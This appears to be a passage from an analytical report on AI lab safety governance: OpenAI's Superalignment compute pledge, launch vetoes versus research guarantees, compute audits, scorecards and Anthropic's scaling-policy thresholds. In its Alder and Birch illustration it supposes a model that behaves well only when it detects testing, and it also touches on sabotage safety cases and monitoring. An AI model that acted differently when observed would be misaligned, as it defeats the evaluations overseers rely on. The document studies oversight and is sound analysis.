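In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It said it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment.

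The original announcement supports part of this answer. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it did not promise the Superalignment team every chip. But the stated purpose was aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. The reply to the senators replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", a much larger category that includes most of what a company has to do before a launch anyway.

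Under the broader reading, OpenAI's later safety monitoring, which Constantin reported as adding a 20% compute overhead, would count towards the pledge. But that monitoring covers models OpenAI is already training or using. A company could therefore meet a large "safety" target with monitoring alone and have nobody working on the problems of later models.

### Why the base matters

Even on a generous reading, the pledge would have given researchers a shrinking share of the company's compute. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and gave researchers the promised 20 units at 5 a year for four years. Suppose also that the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that. This growth rate is realistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for Epoch AI that OpenAI's spending on compute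 roughly triples every year.

| Year | Compute used | Fixed pledge | Pledge as a share of that year's compute | 20% of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 800 |

The researchers would get 20 units over the four years. If the promise had been 20% of each year's compute, as the headline suggested, they would have got 800, or 40 times as much. The most favorable reading of a fixed base would give them 20 units every year, perhaps because "compute secured" meant a set of chips they could keep using. That would add up to 80 units, only 2% of the four-year total.

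Delivering late would burden the company even less. In the fourth year it uses about 7.4 units a day, so it could provide all 20 units in less than three days. OpenAI could therefore have refused the Superalignment team's requests throughout 2023 and 2024 and still have kept the literal promise, as long as it provided the compute by July 2027. So the company's statement that it is upholding the commitment and the researchers' complaints could both be true. An annual minimum would have prevented such a delay by requiring OpenAI to provide some of the compute each year.

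Anthropic made no such pledge, but its spending gives an idea of what one would be worth now. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You's figures). Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is about $87 million, or $22 million a year over four years. That is about 0.05% of the company's current spending of nearly $40 billion a year.

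A share of research compute is probably a better base than a share of all compute. Much of the growth in a company's total compute goes into answering customers' questions, and 25 researchers might not have good uses for 540 units just because a chatbot became popular. Research compute grows when the company puts more into developing new models, which is when safety researchers have more to catch up with. However, managers could shrink this base by reclassifying research as product work.

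### Later teams at OpenAI

OpenAI disbanded another forward-looking team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities.) Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced the decision along with his own departure. According to Quartz, the team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more advanced AI. OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers to a group under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and reassigned the others to various teams.

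AGI Readiness did not replace Superalignment, because many of its questions concerned policy and society more than the workings of models. But some were just as distant from any launch as Superalignment's questions. A policy researcher who resigned after the closure had worked on tests for dangerous abilities, on whether AI systems might be sentient and on how to govern AI agents. In a farewell message, the researcher thanked OpenAI for supporting such neglected work but no longer saw a place to continue it there. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by August 2024.

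OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Early in 2026 the company closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Despite the team's name, its job was not to study how models behave, so its closure is poor evidence about the funding of technical research.

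OpenAI moved people to other teams in all three cases, and this can be good for safety in the short run. An alignment researcher who joins the group training the next model can apply a finding immediately, without first persuading another department to read about it. But the researcher's new manager has a model to finish, so there may no longer be anyone assigned to questions that will matter in five years. Outsiders also have more trouble seeing how much of the work continues, because there is no team whose members they can count.

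If a company promises resources to a named team, it can end the commitment by closing the team. A commitment to a purpose survives a reorganization, but nobody in particular may be able to claim the resources. OpenAI's pledge, at least in its longer wording, was to a purpose, superintelligence alignment. After May 2024 the company still had that obligation, but the 25 people with the strongest reason to insist on it were working elsewhere in the company. A drafter could avoid both problems by promising resources to a purpose and naming an officer who must request them and report what arrived.

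### Measuring safety's share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much compute the company uses for safety work. It also gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

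The 6% is a share of research and development, so safety's share of everything Anthropic runs, including the models that serve customers, must be lower. If research and development took two-thirds of the total, for example, safety work would have used about 4% of the total. The estimate covers safety work in general, so long-horizon research presumably got only part of that share.

The 6% figure does not necessarily show neglect, however. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. Someone studying a model's internals might work for months on a small number of chips, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train Astra. A company could therefore have well over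 6% of its researchers working on safety with only 6% of its research compute. Counting staff as well as compute would give a fairer picture.

The 6% estimate also covers only one week, and safety's share could look small during a large training run or big between runs. Regular figures would be more informative, particularly if they showed whether safety research loses compute in the weeks before a launch. Because the estimate describes past use, Anthropic could halve safety's share next month without breaking a promise.

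Still, compute is a good basis for a guarantee because outsiders have some chance of checking it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Researchers' freedom to choose their questions would be much harder to audit. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor measures like this one.

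*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such an audit could work. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for every job that runs on its chips. It would then adjust the hours for how powerful each type of chip is, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in capability research, but an auditor could use the same log to verify a minimum for safety research.

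They admit that the basic version would not hold up against a company with a strong reason to cheat, and they estimate that extra precautions could limit the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 66% of compute or 20%, the two cases in their example. It would be much less useful for safety research, because if the error is six percentage points of all compute, it could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

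Classifying the jobs is probably harder than counting them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) warn that companies would reframe their work to keep it out of the capabilities category. They recommend counting doubtful cases as capability research, even though this will catch some work that does not speed up AI progress. A research guarantee would also tempt companies to reframe their work. A company behind on its safety commitment could relabel ordinary work on getting models to follow instructions as "alignment", and the label would not be wrong, since following instructions is part of alignment. Westover and Sheffield's rule would stop most of this relabeling, but it would also exclude some useful projects that serve both safety and capabilities.

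## How the two differ and why they are confused

A company can have either a launch veto or a research guarantee without the other. As an illustration, two imagined companies, Alder and Birch, each spend $100 million a year on safety.

At Alder, three outside directors must approve every release. No executive can overrule them, and they can take as long as they like. Alder spends all of the $100 million on pre-release tests, misuse filters and the staff who run them. Birch has a research lab with a $2 billion endowment that pays out 5% a year. The lab's charter entitles it to a tenth of the company's research compute, and its scientists choose their own questions. At Birch, only the chief executive can stop a launch.

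Suppose each company trains a model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. A tester at Alder notices, and the directors block the release. Engineers retrain the model until it passes, but a model that recognizes tests might pass them without having improved. Nobody at Alder has studied how models recognize tests, and the directors can't order anyone to start. They can hold the model back indefinitely or approve it on evidence they don't trust.

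Birch's scientists have worked on this problem for three years and know which internal activity appears when a model recognizes a test. When they suppress that activity, the model behaves badly. They send the chief executive a clear report, but the chief executive releases the model the day before a competitor's planned launch.

Neither company has broken a commitment.

| Launch veto? | Research guarantee? | What goes wrong |
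|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (Alder) | The company can stop a dangerous launch but does not learn how to make the model safe. Blocks get longer, and so does the list of executives who want to weaken the veto. |
| No | Yes (Birch) | Researchers may find the problem and even a remedy, but executives can launch without using it. |
| Yes | Yes | The veto holder may never see the research, or the research may have no bearing on the models awaiting approval. If one board controls both arrangements, it can weaken both at one meeting. |
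| No | No | Every launch depends on the executives' judgement, and staff may first meet a new problem after customers do. |

Real companies don't fit neatly into these rows. Google DeepMind looks a little like Birch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with 40 publications since 2023 on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, but reports that it is unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The first version of the company's safety framework said it would pause deployment or development in some circumstances. The next version said it might, and the two latest make no such commitment. However, the 40 publications show only past work, and Google DeepMind could cut the research next year without breaking a promise.

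### Forbidding and spending

A company obeys a veto by not launching a model, and it obeys a research guarantee by spending money. If busy people forget to ask a committee for the approval a release needs, the model stays unreleased, but if they forget the guarantee, the researchers get nothing.

A veto also applies to only a few events, such as major launches, and part-time directors can prepare for a few of those a year. Companies reallocate compute constantly, and a guarantee of compute for safety research has to hold every time. Suppose a safety team is entitled to 1,000 chips, and every Monday a manager borrows 300 of them for the week to deal with an urgent product problem. Each loan is small and has a good reason, but over a year the team loses 30% of its compute and never runs an experiment that needs all 1,000 chips at once.

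OpenAI denied the Superalignment team compute in much the same way, refusing one request after another, and never had to announce that it was dropping the pledge. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

A broken veto is easier to prove than a broken research guarantee. If a committee refuses a release and the company sells the model anyway, the sale is proof of the breach. Proving that a company broke a research guarantee requires usage records for the whole period it covers and an agreed definition of safety research.

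### Two hard cases

A veto over training runs seems closer to a research guarantee than a veto over releases does, because a big training run uses compute that safety researchers could use. Suppose a company has set aside 40% of its research compute for a new model, and a committee blocks the run for three months. The committee has ruled out one use of those chips but hasn't chosen another, so managers could give them to safety researchers, to customers, or to smaller experiments in preparation for the same model.

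The researchers get three more months before a more capable model exists, which helps somewhat, but they can't plan a two-year project around a halt that might end within days.

A committee with a veto over all training could also block safety research, because some researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can study how the misbehaviour develops.

The committee could use its veto to bargain for a research guarantee. It might approve the run only if the company agrees in writing to give the alignment team 10% of its research compute for the next two years. The committee would still need some way to enforce the deal after the run had started.

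The other hard case is a release gate that a model can pass only with a new scientific result. OpenAI's rule for models at its Critical level could become one, because the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and perhaps nobody knows how to build them. Even then, the company need not do the research itself. It can wait for a university or a competitor to publish the answer, give up on that kind of model, or change the gate. Meta changed its gate in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's earlier framework required the company to stop if a model reached the critical threshold, and the new version replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations".

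The power to block a release also doesn't require anyone to start safety research early. Once a model is awaiting approval, the research needed to get it approved is short-horizon safety work, however deep the science, because the current model depends on the result. The researchers have a launch date to meet, and their funding may end when the model is approved. Work on the same question would have been long-horizon research if it had started five years earlier.

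### May 2024 at OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI closed its main long-term safety research team and set up a safety committee, and some people thought the committee replaced the team.

Jan Leike's last day at OpenAI was May 16. The next day, he posted an explanation of his resignation that included two complaints. He wrote that his team had struggled to get compute for its research and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (CNN, 2024). A company could fix either problem without fixing the other, for example by adopting a more careful launch process without giving its researchers more compute.

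Leike did not separate the complaints very sharply himself. In Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he lists alignment, security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society as subjects that he thought deserved much more of the company's effort. All of this work was meant to prepare for "the next generations of models", a phrase that covers both short-horizon work and research on much later systems.

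Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied on Saturday in a statement reproduced in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They pointed to the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely and to the Preparedness Framework. They were not sure when future models would reach the company's safety bar for releases, and they said it was fine if that delayed a launch. They also called scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check) a hard problem that needed solving, and they promised to continue research on "different timescales". Their most concrete assurance was about launch dates, and they never mentioned compute, though Leike had said that researchers couldn't get enough chips.

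OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, eleven days after Leike's posts. In a Fortune article that day, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) wrote that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled, and described Leike and Sutskever as former members of "the safety committee". But they had led a group of researchers who ran experiments and had no say over launches. The new committee was only advisory at that stage, so it could not block a launch either.

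The committee was well placed to address the complaint about culture and processes, since its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes. But Altman was a member, which was an obvious weakness because Leike was complaining about the company's leadership.

The committee could also have responded to the complaint about compute by recommending that alignment researchers get more chips. It had a broad remit to make recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions", and OpenAI had appointed its head of alignment science, John Schulman, as a member.

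The recommendations that OpenAI published in September covered governance, security, transparency, work with outside organizations and a single safety framework for launches. One called for more staff in round-the-clock security operations, but none promised staff or compute for long-horizon research. The nearest to that was a reorganization that brought the research, safety and policy teams closer together. The committee got the authority to delay releases, but the complaint about compute received no public answer. The committee may have said more in private.

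### Why people confuse them

People confuse the power to block releases with protection for long-term research partly because they use the word "safety" for both. OpenAI (2024) published a "safety update" on May 21, four days after Leike's posts. It listed ten practices, including pre-release testing, alignment research, protecting children, election integrity, cybersecurity and board oversight of launches. Even the entry on alignment and safety research was mostly about making current models follow instructions and resist attempts to get around their safeguards. The company said its investment in safety would "only increase over time". It could keep that promise by hiring more people to monitor for abuse while the budget for long-term research fell.

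People who ask specifically about research can still get an answer about safety in general. In their letter about the Superalignment pledge, U.S. senators asked about computing resources for AI safety research, and OpenAI replied with its broad reading of the pledge. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* then reported that the company would keep its promise of 20% of its computing resources for "safety-related research". A reader could easily have concluded that a fifth of OpenAI's chips were running safety experiments.

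The two are also confused because the same people often do both jobs. Besides Schulman, the original committee included Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on preparedness, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI put tests for dangerous abilities and research on models' internals in one list of teams under two leaders. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan was already chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer.

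It makes sense for safety researchers to also review launches, because someone who studies how models deceive people will probably ask better questions. But their research may suffer, because a launch review has a deadline and the research usually doesn't. An outsider who sees a respected researcher on a review committee may still assume that the person's research is doing well.

Publicity is a third cause, though the evidence for it is mixed. Refusals of compute stay hidden because nobody outside a company notices an experiment that did not run, and employees may be afraid to talk about it. The people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team's refused requests stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI, or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back those shares if they criticized it. Altman said that he had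 not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but it could still have kept people quiet.

OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays, but the public learned of them only when Zico Kolter testified in May 2026. A blocked launch ought to be much more visible than a research team's lost compute, since customers notice when a model is late. Fortune reported the committee's creation the same day. Outsiders hear about new powers quickly, but they may not learn for years, if ever, that those powers were used or that a research team lost compute.

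### What safety scorecards count

Scorecards could correct this by reporting what companies spend on safety research. The best-known is probably the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. None of the indicators measures the staff, money or compute a company gives its own safety research. But the index records some of the money companies give to outsiders, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research.

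Published rules have their own category, "Safety Frameworks", which makes up a sixth of a company's overall score. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in another category and is measured by counting publications. The count combines long-term research, such as work on models' internals, with tests for dangerous abilities, which a company may need for its next launch.

Publications also come out long after a company decides to fund the work, so the number published in a year can misrepresent that year's investment. By the institute's count, OpenAI published 2 pieces of relevant research in 2023 and 12 in 2024, even though it closed its Superalignment team in 2024.

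The institute tried to get better figures through a survey, which asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team and whether the team did immediate product safety or forward-looking research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported at least ten people on a team for immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without giving their size.

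The grades therefore rest on what outsiders can see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the evidence as largely public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute acknowledges that it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence. The grading is strict, and no company scored above D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI. But a company can raise its grade by publishing a better framework, while doubling its alignment team's compute would not affect the grade until the team published something.

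### Whether one is evidence of the other

A veto over AI releases might be a sign that a company funds long-term safety research, but it does not guarantee that research. Both depend on leaders who take safety seriously and would presumably want both.

A week after Leike resigned, the law professor Peter Salib concluded in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He treated the nonprofit board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and the Superalignment team as two signs that the company took the dangers of AI seriously. By then the board members most concerned about safety had lost their seats and the team no longer existed. Salib considered whether the team had become unnecessary, but found this implausible because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making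 AI more capable.

The closure may be weaker evidence than Salib thought. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization so they would not be isolated. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

The index offers some evidence that the two go together. The four companies with the highest grades for their safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) produced 123 of the 127 publications that the Future of Life Institute counted. But these four are also large, rich companies with many researchers, which could explain both the detailed frameworks and the publications. A good framework also doesn't guarantee a veto, as Google DeepMind's case shows.

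Even if serious leaders tend to want both, a veto may be only weak evidence that a company funds long-term safety research well. Suppose that half of all AI companies have leaders who are serious about distant risks. Of these companies, 80% set up a launch veto and 60% fund the research well. Of the rest, 40% set up a veto, perhaps to reassure customers, and 10% fund the research well. (These figures are invented, and within each group the two decisions are independent.) A company picked at random then has a 35% chance of funding the research well. If it has a veto, the chance rises to only about 43%, because a veto is easy enough to set up that many less serious companies have one too.

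If every company had to have a veto, the figure would go back to 35%, since a veto would no longer distinguish the serious companies from the others. It could fall below 35% if companies tended to create committees after criticism for cutting research. The events of May 2024 fit that pattern, although OpenAI may have been planning the committee before Leike resigned.

A company can gain a safety committee and lose many of its safety researchers in the same year, as OpenAI did. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) covers the departures. Some of the researchers left before the committee existed, so their departures are weak evidence of how well it worked.

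OpenAI's committee is now even weaker evidence of what its leaders want, because its powers are part of agreements with two attorneys general. The committee would remain even if the leaders lost all interest in long-horizon research. Tech Brew reported that when the New Yorker asked Altman about safety, he said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but was not more specific.

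## Whether release gates lead companies to fund long-horizon research

A release gate could lead a company to spend more on research, even if a launch veto is weak evidence about its existing research budget. Managers who expect a future model to fail its safety review have a commercial reason to fund work now that would help it pass. The people who developed the first safety frameworks hoped for this effect. It has happened to some extent, but it has been much stronger for work that helps with the next gate than for work that might help with a gate several years away.

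### The argument and who made it

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it expected the policy's implied pause in training to push the company to "solve the necessary safety issues as a way to unlock further scaling". If its rivals adopted similar policies, the companies might all compete to solve safety problems, which Anthropic called a "race to the top".

A promise that ties safeguards to a capability threshold is called an if-then commitment, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). These commitments are attractive because they let companies prepare for severe risks without slowing down before they need to. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped refine the idea, expected even rough early policies to create urgency about protective measures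 and to make a pause more likely if a company could not get those measures ready in time.

As a case for long-horizon research, the argument needs five premises:

1. The gate binds, so the company really would hold back a model that failed.
2. To pass, the company has to produce evidence that the model is safe.
3. Producing that evidence takes research, because quick fixes are not enough.
4. Some of the research has to start years before the model exists.
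5. The company will pay for the research before it lowers the bar or simply waits.

If any of these is false, a company can have a strict gate and no reason to fund distant work.

### Whether gates bind

Release gates sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI's delayed releases show. But to fund a four-year project because of a gate, a manager has to believe that the gate will block a release four years from now and that the block will be expensive, and a few short delays are weak evidence for that.

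Anthropic's commitment to pause was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. With several companies close together at the frontier, that condition would not have been hard to meet. Even before Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause.

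### Whether passing takes research

A company can often pass a release gate by showing that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which requires good tests but no progress on making a dangerous model safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. It accepts that the argument may at first be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the systems can't do. This is sensible while models are weak, but it means that a company may not need better evidence until its models are already capable enough to be dangerous.

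Flawed evidence does not always stop a launch, either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR published a review and then an update, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. By then it was May, and customers had been using the model for about three months.

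The best evidence that gates lead to research comes from Anthropic's early experience. Its first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included models that would be of real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The policy required that the version customers used never give that help, even when leading experts worked with AI engineers to get it. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (November 2023) that meeting this requirement would take research breakthroughs. He also said that several teams, including the one that studies models' internals (interpretability), had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

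Much interpretability research is long-horizon, so the chief executive is in effect saying that a release gate led his company to hire long-horizon researchers. However, he gave no numbers, and he was recommending the policy to governments.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are largely security controls and misuse filters. Building filters that were hard to bypass took research, and Anthropic still regards the pressure its policy created as a past success. But most of the research that the gate produced was on the problem Anthropic had to solve before its next launches. A company can install a filter around its main model without learning anything about how that model forms its aims, which it would need to know to align a much more capable successor.

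### Whether the research has to start years ahead

In 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-4 to be harder to meet than earlier levels. It thought the level might require solving open research problems, such as how to use interpretability to demonstrate that a model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways. Christiano agreed that the safety case at this level would need new science. A company can't produce new science on demand for a launch in six months, so it seems that the research does need to start early.

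Researchers also need to know roughly what they are preparing for. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and since February 2026 it has specified safeguards for only the next level of capability. Anthropic considers going further too rigid, which is reasonable because a standard written in 2023 for a model built in 2028 could easily address the wrong danger. But without standards for later levels, a research director has little to cite when asking for five years of funding.

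A company may also delay research because it expects the work to get cheaper. Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to concentrate on new ideas for alignment and monitoring. If AI could do for $1 million in 2028 what costs $10 million today, a company facing a release gate in 2030 would save money by waiting. The risk is that the automated researcher may not be trustworthy, and the postponed research was partly intended to test that.

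### Whether the company will pay

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a company will pay for the research. A company that can't pass its own release gate can rewrite the rule, release the model only to selected customers, wait for someone else to publish a solution, or maintain that the model is below the threshold, all of which are cheaper than funding the research.

Anthropic rewrote the rule. Williams and Freund describe three choices it had: keep the commitment and pause when necessary, keep the commitment and use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They think the last was best. They don't list more research as a choice, presumably because it could no longer deliver the safeguards in time. Anthropic moved some requirements from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing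 a model. It had concluded that it would cost too much to meet some of its old commitments alone.

Its replacement for them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that are meant to be "ambitious, yet achievable". Gates probably work best when they are set this way. A company that can pass a gate easily needs no research to do so, and one that sees no way to pass will change the gate. The pressure to do research is greatest when a hard push over a year or two might be enough to pass. Long-horizon research suits such goals poorly because nobody knows beforehand whether it will succeed, so a manager who has to list achievable goals will tend to leave it out.

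Anthropic's current policy is a partial exception, because one of its thresholds leads directly to ambitious research. The company says that once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, it will fund and complete "moonshot" projects on unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It says it will also use interpretability when it assesses how its models behave. But Anthropic has not stated a budget for this research, and the moonshots concern security, so they would not necessarily help align models.

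### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a blocked launch costs a company $400 million and that the company has $10 million to spend on avoiding one. If it spends the money on short-horizon safety work, such as better filters, the chance of a block falls by 5 percentage points now, which is worth $20 million (0.05 × $400 million).

If the company spends the money on long-horizon research instead, the chance of a block falls by 20 points, but only in four years. That reduction would be worth $80 million if it happened today. The company values money a year from now at 85% of its value today, and it thinks the gate has an 80% chance of staying in place each year. The research is therefore worth 0.20 × $400 million × 0.85⁴ × 0.80⁴, or about $17 million, which is less than the filters are worth. If the gate has a 95% chance of staying in place each year, the research is worth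 about $34 million, much more than the filters.

| Yearly chance that the gate survives | Chance that it lasts four years | Value of the long-horizon research |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | $10 million |
| 80% | 41% | $17 million |
| 83% | 47% | $20 million |
| 95% | 81% | $34 million |

At 80% survival, both projects are worth more than the $10 million they cost, so a company with plenty of people and compute would fund both. It has to choose between them when the same few researchers are the only ones who could do either project. Below about 70% survival, the long-horizon research is worth less than it costs, even if the company has no better use for the money.

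If the company instead adopts a much stricter gate, so that a block costs $800 million, both projects double in value. The filters are then worth $40 million and the research $34 million, so the filters are still worth more. Raising the gate's yearly chance of survival from 80% to 95% also doubles the value of the research, but this change makes it worth more than the filters. For long-horizon research, then, how long a gate is expected to last matters at least as much as how strict it is.

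AI companies have a poor record of keeping promises to pause. Anthropic's implied commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and Meta and Google DeepMind have dropped similar promises. A manager who had watched this might think 80% a generous estimate of the chance that any promise to stop will hold. OpenAI's committee should last longer, because its powers are part of a legal agreement. But the committee uses its own judgement, and its members may want different evidence in 2030 from what they want now. A scientist planning a four-year project needs some idea of what the standard will be and confidence that someone will still enforce it.

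Two of the example's assumptions also favor the research. Four years is fairly quick for a deep problem. If the result took eight years, the research would be worth only about $14 million, even with a 95% chance of survival each year. The example also treats the 20-point improvement as known, but nobody could estimate it with any confidence. The company can estimate what better filters will do from its last few launches.

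### Extra time and bargaining power

A release gate might help safety researchers even if it doesn't lead managers to fund more of their work. While a committee holds back a finished model, the company's safety researchers can study it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to use the most powerful models from one safety level to develop safeguards for the next. But most holds are short, and the researchers who know the model best will probably spend the time getting it approved.

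Safety staff also have more influence when a launch depends on their work. Amodei advised other companies to make clear to everyone that missing a safety deadline would delay training and products, so that teams would take safety requirements into account when planning for expansion. Managers then have a good reason to give these safety teams what they ask for. The head of a safety department could use some of that influence to get compute for long-term research, but a team with no part in any launch, such as OpenAI's former Superalignment team, has little to bargain with on its own.

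### How launch testing draws in researchers

A gate makes launch testing more valuable, and many of the people who are good at it could otherwise do long-horizon research. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. In one of their examples, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores might lead them to neglect teaching curiosity and creative thinking.

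Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week for launch tests and long-horizon research, and finds the two equally tiring. On a fixed salary, the researcher loses nothing by splitting the time evenly, as the company would like. If the company adds even a small bonus for each completed test, the researcher earns the most by spending all 40 hours on tests. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an essential task goes unmeasured, an employer may do best to offer no bonus.

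Managers are under pressure to favor work that is rewarded, even if researchers care about their own work and won't abandon it for a small bonus. A test result is available within days and may decide whether a product ships, while nobody can tell after a year whether work on a theory of how models generalize is going well. Because a stricter gate increases the reward only for the tests, it could reduce long-horizon research without anyone intending to cut it.

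Companies can reply that a gate increases the total amount of safety work, as Amodei's account of hiring suggests, so long-horizon research may grow even if its share of the budget shrinks. That depends on whether the new people are free to do it. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, which in an AI company would mean a research team with no launch duties. But a strange result in a launch test can start a good research project, and a separate team might miss it. Lending researchers to launches for a fixed few weeks a year might preserve most of the benefit of working on those tests.

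### The motive not to declare a threshold

If crossing a capability threshold leads to expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a motive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The old rules rewarded the company for not declaring high levels of capability, which could mislead the public about the risk.

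Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for argument a threshold can leave. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain.

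In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it was still below the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and it is hard to believe anyone can measure AI progress that precisely. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

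On November 10, nearly nine months after dropping its implied commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing fits the theory that companies admit to crossing thresholds more readily when the consequences for them are smaller. But Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, and METR had published its doubts five days before the announcement, so the timing doesn't prove much.

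This motive can harm long-horizon research because some of that research looks for better ways to reveal what a model can do. A researcher who invents a more sensitive test for sabotage may give the company a reason to delay its next product. Managers who want to avoid that delay can fund other work without having to suppress the test.

One remedy is to have outsiders do the measuring. Another is to attach milder requirements to earlier thresholds, so that no single finding is so burdensome, which Anthropic has suggested may be sensible. A company can also act on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, without waiting for a dispute over a measurement to be resolved. Outsiders then have to trust the forecasts, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them.

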